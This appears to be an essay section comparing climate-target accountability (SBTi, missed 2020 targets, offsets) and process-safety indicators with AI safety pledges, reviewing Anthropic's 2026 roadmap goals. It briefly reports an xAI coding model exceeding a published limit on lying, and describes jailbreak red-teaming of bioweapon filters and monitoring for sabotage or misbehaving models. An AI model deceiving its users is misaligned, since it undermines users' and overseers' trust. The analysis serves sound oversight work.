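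Next, a body that SBTi recognises checks the target against the standard, but does not check the emissions data. Large companies, and medium-sized ones in rich countries, must pay an independent firm to review their baseline. After that, every company must publish its direct emissions and those from its electricity use each year, along with what it has done and what obstacles it faces.

At the end of the five years, the company must report the result for each target separately, even if it has combined several into one headline figure. Larger companies need an outside review of this report too, and the main results go on SBTi's public dashboard.

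Under Version 2.0, SBTi asks companies for "best efforts", and a company that misses its target can stay in the scheme and set a new target from its latest emissions. Suppose the company in the example emits 90,000 tonnes in 2030 instead of 79,000, and still has to get down to 10,000 by 2050. On a straight line, it must now cut 4,000 tonnes a year instead of 3,450, but the level due in 2035 rises from 61,750 tonnes to 70,000. It doesn't have to make up for the extra tonnes it has already emitted. SBTi plans to set a minimum amount of progress that companies must show before they can renew.

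The best-efforts rule is a reasonable way to make targets less rigid, since a company can't control how quickly its suppliers or the power grid change. But it may make a validated target less informative. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that, with so much flexibility, SBTi's approval might not distinguish ambitious targets from those that barely meet the basic requirements.

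### What became of the targets for 2020

In 2017 Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from 2013 levels. In 2020 the airline's financial statements did not mention the target. Finnair had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045 (Columbia News Service, *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025).

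This is common. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of the company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. They counted a target as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then without achieving it.

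| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release on the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones, so a disappearance doesn't prove failure. But where the researchers could work out the result from a company's published emissions, 63% would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320 companies, the real failure rate would be about 28%, more than three times the official one. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020. The study may also understate the problem, because it left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

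In the energy sector, only two companies reported a failure, while about 39% let their targets disappear. Disappearances were more common in countries with carbon pricing or compulsory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, but acknowledge that companies elsewhere may report their successes less accurately. If the first explanation is right, raising the penalty for a miss could lead more companies to drop their targets unless they also have to report what happened to every target.

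Companies faced almost no penalty for missing their targets. The researchers found no significant change in these companies' share prices over the three days around the news, or afterwards in their environmental ratings, the tone of their media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets, however, had improved both their ratings and their coverage.

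Of the 78 companies that missed their targets and whose sustainability reports the researchers found, 26 acknowledged the failure, including all three that the media covered. After articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx appeared, the companies' shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to what the researchers expected, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Investors and the press may therefore punish a company more for admitting a failure than for hiding one, though two cases are weak evidence.

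The study is limited because companies reported their own progress, and those that chose to set 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP. Even so, 61% is a respectable success rate for voluntary promises. It is less clear whether the targets caused the cuts.

### Whether real cuts follow

*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) reviews 20 studies of companies in the SBTi system, and their findings conflict. It reports that Bolton and Kacperczyk found real but small reductions after companies committed to targets, and that the companies making commitments tended to have lower emissions already. Gehrke and colleagues found emissions 4% to 15% lower at companies with science-based targets. But Berg and colleagues found no evidence that setting a target led to cuts once they accounted for whether companies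 had their data independently checked. Companies that had their data checked later reduced their carbon intensity by 3.3%. Outside checks may therefore matter more than targets, though a company already planning to cut emissions might be more willing to pay for a check.

Part of the disagreement may come from gaps in SBTi's records. Until February 2023, SBTi silently deleted companies from its list if they failed to submit a target on time, so anyone who downloaded the list later would have seen mostly companies that had followed through. Kaspereit pieced together monthly copies of SBTi's dashboard from the Internet Archive to recover the missing companies, and found that the current list could omit up to a quarter of the early participants.

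More recent figures come from *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), a report for the business research group The Conference Board on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Among those with a target for direct emissions, 58% reported flat or rising direct emissions between 2021 and 2025. The share was 62% for supply-chain emissions and 40% for purchased electricity. These companies could still meet their targets with a late effort, as Jones acknowledges, but every year of delay makes the remaining cuts steeper.

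Only 24% of the sustainability executives in Jones's polling were confident in most of their targets, and 55% named cost or competition for capital as a likely reason to change or delay one. The AI boom is part of this competition. In 2025, Google's electricity demand rose by 37%. Amazon's electricity emissions rose by 34% that year, largely because of data centres. Both companies signed the White House and Seoul pledges on AI. A dated target with an agreed measure makes it easy for outsiders to see when a company is falling behind, but it does little to stop the company from spending the money on something more profitable.

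### The 239 companies that missed SBTi's deadline

SBTi also gave companies that announced they would set a net-zero target 24 months to submit one for validation. In March 2024 SBTi reported that 239 of 590 companies with net-zero pledges had missed that deadline, according to Bloomberg's *CO2 Watchdog Delists Net Zero Pledges of More Than 200 Companies*. They included Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. By then SBTi had stopped deleting such companies and was publicly marking them "commitment removed".

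Few of the companies that missed the SBTi deadline delivered later, as with the Seoul deadline. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, these companies set a course without SBTi* (2025) found that by July 2025 only 17 of the 239 had since got a net-zero target validated. Some had turned to other schemes, such as the Climate Pledge, which has a goal of net zero by 2040 but no limit on offsets. Unilever told Trellis that it was still aiming for net zero by 2039, under a different definition from SBTi's.

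The "removed" mark also made some companies look worse than they were. Nearly 60% of the 239 already had near-term targets, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. Microsoft objected in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that its goals had not changed and that it still had a validated near-term target. If a register records only "removed", readers can't tell a company that gave up from one that disagreed with the standard. The register should at least give the reason and link to the company's reply.

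SBTi's own explanation is that when the companies joined its campaign, they promised to meet a net-zero standard that hadn't been written yet, and some later found that they couldn't. AI companies take the same risk if they promise to follow future standards for testing or security.

### Four ways to weaken a target

The simplest way for a company to make a climate target easier without changing its headline number is to measure from a year when its emissions were high. If a company emitted 120,000 tonnes in its worst year and emits 100,000 today, it can meet a promised 20% cut from the worst year by cutting only another 4,000 tonnes. Version 2.0 of SBTi's standard therefore requires companies to use the most recent year with full data as the baseline, unless they can publicly justify a different one. A company could still delay its cuts until after the baseline year so that they count towards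 the target.

A company can also change what it counts. If it sells a factory, its emissions fall even if the new owner runs the factory as before. SBTi requires the company to recalculate its baseline when such changes together alter any of the three scopes by 5% or more, and to publish the reason. In the earlier example, selling a factory that emits 15,000 tonnes would reduce the baseline to 85,000 tonnes and the 2030 target to 67,150, so the company would gain nothing from the sale. Selling one that emits 4,000 tonnes would fall below the threshold, and the company could count the sale as almost a full year's cuts. Any threshold leaves some room for this, but without one the company would have to recalculate after every trivial change.

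Offsets and certificates are a third way. With an offset, a company pays someone else to cut or absorb emissions and subtracts the result from its own. A third of companies plan to rely on removals by forests and other natural systems, but only 4% have set separate targets for removals, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025). Without a separate target, readers can't tell how much a company intends to cut its own emissions.

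Electricity certificates have a similar effect. Jones found that between 2021 and 2025 the median S&P 500 company's electricity emissions fell by 39% when calculated from the power grids it used, but by 59% when calculated from the clean-energy contracts and certificates it had bought. Nvidia reported zero emissions by the second method in 2025 despite substantial emissions by the first. SBTi's Version 2.0 still lets companies use certificates that meet its conditions, but companies must separately report any that don't change their physical emissions and cannot claim those as reductions of their own.

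Finally, a company can replace a target before it falls due, as Finnair did. Companies often have good reasons for this, such as a merger or better data, and Jones distinguishes retreats from corrections to the calculations and changes to an unworkable timetable. Outsiders can tell these apart only if the company publishes the old target next to the new one and explains the difference. Version 2.0 requires companies to report any revised target and the reasons for the change. The rule takes effect only in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it will stop targets from disappearing.

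### What AI pledges could borrow

None of these studies looked at AI safety pledges, so we can only infer whether their results apply to such pledges. The comparison is weakest on measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and scientists can convert other greenhouse gases into the same unit. AI safety has no common unit, and nobody knows how to add the risk of a stolen model to the risk of one that deceives its users, or how to compare either risk between companies.

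Even in climate policy, the unit works less well for things a company doesn't control. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* notes that a company's supply-chain emissions may not be comparable from year to year, because its business and market share keep changing. An AI developer's products change even faster. It might replace its main model several times in a year, so a score for the old model could be a poor guide to the new one.

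There is also no known path to zero risk from AI. SBTi can derive a yearly rate of emissions cuts because it knows roughly where emissions have to be in 2050, and a company that meets each five-year target will get there. No one can calculate what share of the risk from AI a developer should have removed by 2028, so a promise to cut "AI risk" by 4.2% a year would look precise but mean nothing. A more capable model could bring back risks that the developer had under control.

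Partial success may also be worth less in AI safety than in cutting emissions. A company that plans to cut emissions by 21,000 tonnes and manages only 10,000 still helps the climate. Half-finished protection for a model's weights may be worth much less, since a thief needs only one way in. Interim targets for AI should therefore be steps that are useful on their own, such as closing a particular security gap, in case the company never reaches the next one.

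A developer that wants its model weights to withstand government-backed hackers by 2030 might promise an outside security test by the end of 2027, repairs to every serious flaw by mid-2028, and a second test in 2029. Anthropic has published similar dated goals since 2026. Such steps can be checked, but they don't add up to the final goal the way SBTi's yearly emissions cuts do. The developer could complete all three steps and still be vulnerable, so somebody has to keep reviewing whether they are the right ones.

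Other parts of the climate pledge system, such as baselines, don't depend on a common unit. A developer that promises to fix flaws in its safeguards faster could publish how long repairs took this year, how it measured the time and which models it included. It would then need a rule for new models, much like SBTi's rule for sold factories. Without one, it could argue that its pledge never applied to a new model, as xAI did when its coding model exceeded the published limit on lying.

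A public register would also work for AI pledges, and it would take much less work to maintain than one for climate. SBTi tracks about 10,000 companies, whereas only twelve had published AI safety frameworks by December 2025. METR already lists the frameworks and their versions. A register of pledges would also record each promise's original wording, due date, later changes and final result. It should keep withdrawn promises visible, because SBTi's silent deletions hid the companies that researchers most needed to see.

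AI companies currently get more attention than the companies in the 2020 study did. Journalists reported xAI's missed deadline within days, but only because the Midas Project had been watching for it. To make such attention more dependable, Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce the results of their emissions targets on a date set in advance, as they do with their earnings. An AI pledge could do this in two sentences:

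> On 31 January 2029 we will publish the result of every target in this document, including any we have changed or withdrawn. For each one we will give the original wording, the baseline, the final figure or evidence, and the reason for any change.

The clause only slightly reduces a company's flexibility, because the company can still drop a bad target as long as it reports doing so.

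## Publishing dated safety goals: Anthropic's roadmap in 2026

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published a list of dated safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and kept a public record of what became of each one. Climate researchers had to compile a similar record themselves, although Anthropic's record is kept by the same company that sets the goals. By late November Anthropic had closed five of its first eight goals, which provides some evidence of how dated goals work at a frontier developer.

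### How the roadmap works

Anthropic introduced the roadmap with Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, announced on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets and promised to grade its progress openly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company has to maintain a roadmap, say whether it achieves the goals and set new ones when it does. The policy does not require Anthropic to meet the goals. The company can also change them, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not meet it.

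A full entry has a goal, a target date, the company's confidence level and a test of success. In one entry, Anthropic aimed to get better at finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of success. The test was a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'. Some entries have fewer parts, such as the goal of publishing policy proposals, which had a date but no confidence level or test.

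Anthropic (2026) logs changes on the roadmap page, with a date and usually a reason. It moves the old wording to an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), so anyone can compare a goal's February wording with the version the company later declared complete. The public roadmap leaves out details that might help an attacker or a competitor. The complete version is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors.

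One of Anthropic's two stated purposes for publishing the roadmap is to coordinate work inside the company. Many of the goals need people from different departments, and Anthropic hopes that making a goal public will act as a "forcing function", a pressure that gets the work done. According to the policy, such work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", so safety staff can point to a published date when another team wants the same engineers.

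The second purpose is to set an example. Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish their own goals, and that policymakers and customers will learn where safety practices are heading. There is some precedent, since Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Williams and Freund also hope that other companies will copy the roadmap, but worry that some will copy only the weakened commitments that came with it. Other developers have occasionally set a single date, as xAI did for its final framework, but a roadmap requires a set of goals and an ongoing duty to report on them.

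### The eight goals of February 2026

The table shows what had happened to each of the original goals by 24 November 2026.

| Goal | Original date | Later changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April, with new dates of 15 May and 30 September; the May date later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved"; off the roadmap since 19 October |
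| Principles for data retention | 1 April 2026 | Report finished 29 March; decision on 5 May to set no follow-up goal | Completed |
| A roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None before completion; two new policy goals added 19 October | Declared met 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Rule on publishing updates reworded 10 July | Partly unmet; retired 19 October |
| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed early, on 6 October |
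| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Leveling up security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Data centre security and platform security added 19 October | Open |

A simple success rate would overstate Anthropic's performance because the goals vary so much in difficulty. The two goals due on 1 April required the company to write an internal report and to choose and begin one to three projects. Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting both, and that confidence was reasonable. The stated confidence levels help readers distinguish the easy goals from the ambitious ones, but five closed goals are too few to show whether those levels are reliable.

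### The red-teaming result

Anthropic tested an automated system for finding jailbreaks against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system worked on the same eight questions that outsiders had attempted between 20 April and 11 September, which gave 24 comparisons. It beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

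This is the easiest of the five closed goals to judge because humans and the machine attempted the same task and produced countable results. The original goal set no numerical target, but it named a competitor to beat, which worked almost as well.

A sceptic could still object that the comparison covered only biological weapons, when the goal also included chemical ones. Anthropic had also promised to match the outsiders' collective ability, but it compared its system with the single best entry on each question. Fifty weaker entries might together reveal more kinds of flaw than the best one. The company has not explained how it scored the entries, though it plans a longer blog post. The margin is so wide that these objections probably don't change the verdict, but only Anthropic has the data to settle them.

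The goal also measures how well the company finds holes in its safeguards but doesn't measure how well it fixes them. Anthropic doesn't say in its log how many of the jailbreaks it has since blocked.

### Two documents, one public and one internal

The policy goal was to "develop and share a set of ambitious policy proposals" for managing risks from AI worldwide. Anthropic declared it met on 8 July, a week after the deadline, but had published the proposals on time. The document it counted, its Advanced AI Framework, is dated June 2026, and The Next Web covered it on 10 June in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

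The framework is public, so readers can judge whether it meets the goal. Its proposal to give governments legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue, is ambitious by most standards. But Anthropic (2026) wrote it "primarily with the US federal government in mind", while the goal was about managing risks globally. The company also said it would advocate for its proposals, but there is nothing about advocacy in the log entry.

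Outsiders can't make the same check on data retention. Anthropic promises some customers that it will keep no record of how they use its models. This protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to detect, so the company planned an internal report on how better retention policies could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March, three days early. It was supposed to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wasn't setting one, and on 5 May it announced that it wouldn't set a new goal.

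Anthropic explained that it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and that "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure to finish it. They may well do so, but the company created the roadmap because it believed public goals would help get difficult work done, and it decided that private goals were enough for this project. Outsiders now have no date by which to expect the project to be finished, and they can't read the report that led to it.

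The February wording also contained two different promises. In the summary, Anthropic said it would complete the analysis and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". In the details below, it left itself the option of announcing that there would be no new goal. Anthropic met the detailed version exactly, but someone who read only the summary would think it had dropped half the goal. Drafters who want to keep such an option should state it in the summary.

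### The security prototypes

Anthropic's "moonshot" projects explore unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. In April the company chose two. One was a small-scale prototype of daily work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The other was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's output to prove which weights produced it. This would help reveal whether an intruder had altered or replaced a model.

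The first phase of the extreme-security project, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. The company said it wanted the same people to work on its broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

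This is a sensible reason, and Anthropic gave it ten days before the deadline, when it could still be held to the old date. But the company gave up that deadline to make faster progress on broader improvements that aren't due until July 2027, so nobody can grade the result for more than a year. It has also promised only "a strong majority" of the items on its list.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments, where it was testing how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It "did not focus on" physical controls, "in favor of other work". Physical controls were part of the planned prototype, but only the inventory and the analysis were due by 30 September, so the omission counts as a miss only if the goal is read as covering the whole prototype. Anthropic did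 more than the deadline required by building working environments, though it didn't say that it had finished the analysis of timelines.

The project may have been worth the wait. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were practical, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future".

For the second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all the text its models produce inside the company, which had already revealed one rare, harmless fault. In the same log entry, it changed the name "provable inference" to "inference verification", saying the old name suggested a narrower approach than necessary. A sceptic would notice that Anthropic dropped the word "provable" on the day it declared success. The archive still has the original promise to sign outputs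 "reliably, provably", so a security expert could ask whether the prototype does that.

### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is a public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company set a goal of making its efforts to train Claude in line with the document "more complete and systematic" by 1 October. This was really a bundle of promises, and they fared differently:

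| Promise | What Anthropic reported on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution | Done at first, but no longer routine because it found nothing that other reviews had missed |
| Assess models' behaviour against the Constitution and publish the findings | Done for all assessed models |
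| Use interpretability in the assessments | Done, with evidence in all recent system cards |
| "Thoroughly red-team" the arguments that its models are aligned | Done, but "not as extensively as we had intended" |

Anthropic then retired the whole goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals would be most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more of its thinking but gave no date.

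Anthropic explained one of the two shortfalls well. If a check keeps finding nothing new, staff can reasonably spend their time on something else, and the company repeated the check on another sample before giving this explanation. A sceptic might answer that the check was meant to catch only problems Claude itself could detect, so a clean result doesn't prove that the training data was clean. Still, Anthropic gave evidence for its decision, which others can dispute.

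Anthropic did not explain why it had done less red-teaming than planned. In this work, the company deliberately trains misaligned models to see whether its assessments catch them, which shows how far anyone can trust those assessments. Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of the assessment that didn't rely on interpretability, which appear to include the red-teaming, and only moderately confident about interpretability. It reported success with interpretability but fell short on the red-teaming.

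Anthropic had already changed this goal on 10 July. In February, it promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it "clarified" that the 90 days run from the deployment, inside or outside the company, of a model trained on the new text. Suppose the company rewrites the document on 1 March and first deploys a model trained on it on 1 June. Under the old wording it would have to publish by 30 May, and under the new one by 30 August. A good argument for the change is that a company shouldn't have to publish drafts it never uses. But Anthropic didn't make this argument in the log, and it called the change a clarification even though it moved the deadline later.

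Of the roadmap's four areas (security, safeguards, alignment and policy), only alignment now lacks a dated goal of its own. It may also be the area where a test of success is hardest to write. Words such as "thoroughly" and "systematic" did not define how much red-teaming would have been enough. Because the five promises shared one date and one status line, Anthropic retired them all together. If it had listed them separately, it could have marked three as met and kept the other two open.

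The red-teaming promise could have been more precise:

> By 1 October, one team will train ten models with hidden faults. A second team, which does not know the faults, will assess the models, and we will publish how many faults it found.

Ten is an arbitrary number but hard to dispute, like the two studies in the rewritten research pledge. The first team could still choose faults that are easy to find.

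### What the record shows outsiders

Soon after the new policy's release, the blogger thezvi called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and noted that its roadmap could change at any time. The roadmap has since changed often, with twelve log entries in eight months. One entry corrected a date that the main text had given as 15 September instead of 30 September.

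Even so, outsiders can see far more here than they can with Finnair's vanished climate target. Anthropic left the original wording of its alignment goal online and admitted that it had done less than it intended. Critics can rely largely on the company's own records, as much of this section does.

The record has to be read in full, because the status labels in the archive can make a goal look more or less successful than it was. Anthropic marks the data retention goal "Completed May 5, 2026", which makes it look five weeks late, although the report was early. It marks the security projects "Completed September 30, 2026", without the word "broadly" or any mention of physical controls. It marks the alignment goal "Retired", which leaves unclear whether the company met it, missed it or changed its mind. A fixed set of labels, such as met, partly met, missed and withdrawn, would be less misleading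 and take almost no effort.

Anthropic could also post its results sooner. Two sets of goals were due on 30 September and 1 October, but the company did not report on either until 19 October. The policy requires updates but sets no deadline for posting them after a target date.

The larger weakness is that, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact". Outsiders can read the policy framework and the published Constitution, but they have to take the company's word on the retention report, the prototypes, the jailbreak scores and the training-data checks. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss missed goals in its regular Risk Reports, which the company also writes.

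It is also hard to tell whether the roadmap works as a forcing function. Anthropic finished one ambitious goal three months early, but it might have built the same system without a public date. In two other cases, it judged that the roadmap's pressure was unnecessary or directed at the wrong work. Anthropic could ask employees who saw the priorities change whether a public date ever got them more staff or time.

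### The goals due next

In October Anthropic added two policy goals. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company with roughly an employee's access. The proposal is supposed to cover how to fund the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence, so readers can check whether it answers each question.

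The goal was still open on 24 November, but Anthropic has been gaining experience to draw on. It announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September and had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company acknowledged that there were no standards for evaluators' access and no settled way to fund them.

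Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law, but calls the essay "an early outline". Anthropic might count the essay towards the December goal, much as it counted the Advanced AI Framework in July. If it does, readers can check whether the essay answers the three questions.

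The essay also covers limits on the speed of AI development, the subject of the other new goal. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic will publish a proposal on the pace of development or explain why it decided not to. The company can hardly miss this goal unless it says nothing, so meeting it will be weak evidence of progress.

The next two safety goals are due on 1 January. The first is a system that investigates cyber attacks "with minimal or no human involvement", at first on only some of Anthropic's products. The second is a central record of all critical AI development inside the company, which AI would search for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaving models. Anthropic's policy uses the firm word "achieve", but the second goal's title is "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state", which the company could do without reaching that state.

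These dates rest partly on the roadmap's forecast that AI might dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, by which time Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Two weeks after the filing, the monitoring and investigation goals were still open, with their dates unchanged.

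Whether Anthropic had accomplished "most" of its goals by that point depends on how one counts a goal it retired and one it broadly achieved. The policy still lists systematic alignment assessments, including red-teaming, among the things the company will do at this threshold. But a footnote describes that list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so it's unclear whether the promise still holds after Anthropic retired the goal in October.

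A calendar date alone is not enough if the danger arrives early. A drafter could instead make each goal due on 1 January 2027 or on the day the company decides it has reached the threshold, whichever comes first. Anthropic might object that this would have put it in breach overnight in November. To avoid such a breach, it could allow itself a short, fixed period to catch up, and publish what it was doing about the risk in the meantime.

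## Choosing safety indicators: leading and lagging measures from the process industries

Anthropic's roadmap shows when the company has finished a piece of safety work, but not whether a safeguard still works months later. A pledge about safeguards therefore also needs a measure of their condition. Oil and chemical companies have had to find such measures for their valves, tanks and alarms, and they learned from an explosion at a Texas refinery that the wrong measure can badly mislead them.

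### What BP measured at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a processing tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled while workers were restarting a unit. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), hot flammable liquid poured through the relief devices into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid overflowed the drum and caught fire. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

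Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, reports that the refinery's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. In 2004 the rate improved so much that BP paid a bonus to the whole workforce. Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths.

BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling its major hazards. Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Explosions and toxic releases have other causes, such as corroded pipes and faulty alarms, so a company can prevent nearly every fall while its pipes continue to corrode. As Hopkins points out, nobody in the airline industry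 would judge flight safety by staff injury rates.

BP had a more relevant measure in the refinery's count of spills and other losses of containment, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but it did little with the figure. Half of the typical worker's bonus depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, which BP measured by recordable injuries.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it reports that its chatbot gives fewer offensive answers every year. That is good for users, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

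### Pairing a leading indicator with a lagging one

The usual advice is to combine lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts past failures, such as leaks. A leading indicator shows whether safeguards are in working order before anything goes wrong, such as the share of alarms that pass a routine test.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out a method for choosing leading and lagging indicators with the country's chemical industry association in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), usually known by its catalogue number, HSG254. Under this method, companies set at least one of each for every critical safeguard, which HSE calls "dual assurance". The idea is based on psychologist James Reason's model of safeguards as layers with holes, in which a major accident happens when the holes line up. Routine checks find some holes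 and minor failures reveal others, ideally before the holes line up.

A lagging indicator in this system doesn't have to involve harm. If a hose splits and the liquid runs safely into a drain, the company still counts the leak, because the hose was supposed to contain the liquid.

### The six steps of HSG254

HSE illustrates its method with a site that stores chemicals such as petrol and sulphuric acid in 160 large tanks. Most of the chemicals arrive by ship.

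1. **Put someone in charge.** The company appoints a "champion" to promote the work, and senior managers take part because they will have to act on the results.
2. **Decide what to cover.** Staff list what could go wrong and why. At the storage site, a tank might overfill, a hose might wear out, or a tanker might drive off while still connected.
3. **Set the lagging indicators.** For each safeguard, staff agree on what success would look like. The purpose of inspection and maintenance, for example, is that no equipment fails unexpectedly and leaks. The lagging indicator is then the number of times this happens.
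4. **Set the leading indicators.** Staff pick out the parts of the safeguard that have to work every time or that tend to deteriorate, and choose a measure for each. They also need a tolerance, which is the point at which a poor result goes to senior management.
5. **Collect and present the data.** One person should ideally gather the figures, put them on a single sheet and raise the alarm when a result is outside its tolerance.
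6. **Review the system.** Managers look at the results routinely, and every few years they check whether the indicators and tolerances still fit the risks.

HSE wants the management team, not the person who runs the safeguard, to set the tolerance. Otherwise a maintenance manager who is always behind schedule could decide that the delays are acceptable.

HSE also wants companies to keep the list short, because busy managers lose interest in a long one. In the example, each safeguard gets one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones. For maintenance, HSE chose the share of critical equipment that performs to specification when tested, and the share of repairs finished on time. It rejected a more common measure, the share of inspections done on schedule, because a plant can do every inspection on time even when much of its equipment is broken. It also rejected a count of fires caused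 by faulty electrical equipment, because such fires are too rare for the count to be much use.

Having both kinds of indicator helps managers work out what is wrong when they disagree:

| Leading indicators | Lagging indicator | HSE's likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Satisfactory | The company is measuring something too far removed from the control that matters |
| On target | Poor | The safeguard doesn't do its job, even when staff operate it as intended |

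### The four tiers of RP 754

HSG254 helps a company monitor its own safeguards, but it doesn't let outsiders compare companies. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, to help create indicators for public reporting. API first published the resulting *Recommended Practice 754* in 2010, and it is now in its third edition. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from the most lagging to the most leading. The examples for Tiers 1 and 2 come from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), and those for Tiers 3 and 4 come from Keim's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012).

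| Tier | What it counts | Examples | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | Fire damage of $100,000 or more; 500 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour | The public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Fire damage of $2,500 or more; 50 kg of the same gas | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stopped short of Tier 1 or 2 | Equipment running outside its safe limits | The site's own staff |
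| 4 | How well the company runs its safety management | Training and inspections completed on schedule | The site's own staff |

The definitions for Tiers 1 and 2, including the thresholds in kilograms, are the same for every company. Companies choose their own indicators for the other two tiers, because a plant that only blends liquids has different safeguards from one that works at extreme pressure.

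To compare sites of different sizes, companies turn the count into a rate:

> Tier 1 rate = number of Tier 1 events ÷ hours worked × 200,000

The 200,000 hours is roughly what 100 people work in a year. A site with three events in 1.5 million hours has a rate of 0.4. API leaves out the hours worked on major construction projects, since thousands of temporary builders would lower the rate without making the refinery any safer. Similarly, if an AI developer reported incidents per million conversations, the rate would fall whenever the number of harmless conversations grew, so the developer should also publish the number of incidents.

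Keim, speaking for API, expected the association to publish results for individual companies, starting with the 2014 data, but API's 2022 guide still describes an annual report of industry totals. In 2022 the Chemical Safety Board accepted RP 754 as an adequate response to its request, but regretted that the drafting committee had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. Keim had said that the original committee included people from government and labour organisations. Whatever the committee's makeup, a trade association led the work of defining what its own members must disclose, which invites suspicion, and AI companies would face the same suspicion if they wrote a shared standard by themselves.

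### The dispute over "leading" and "lagging"

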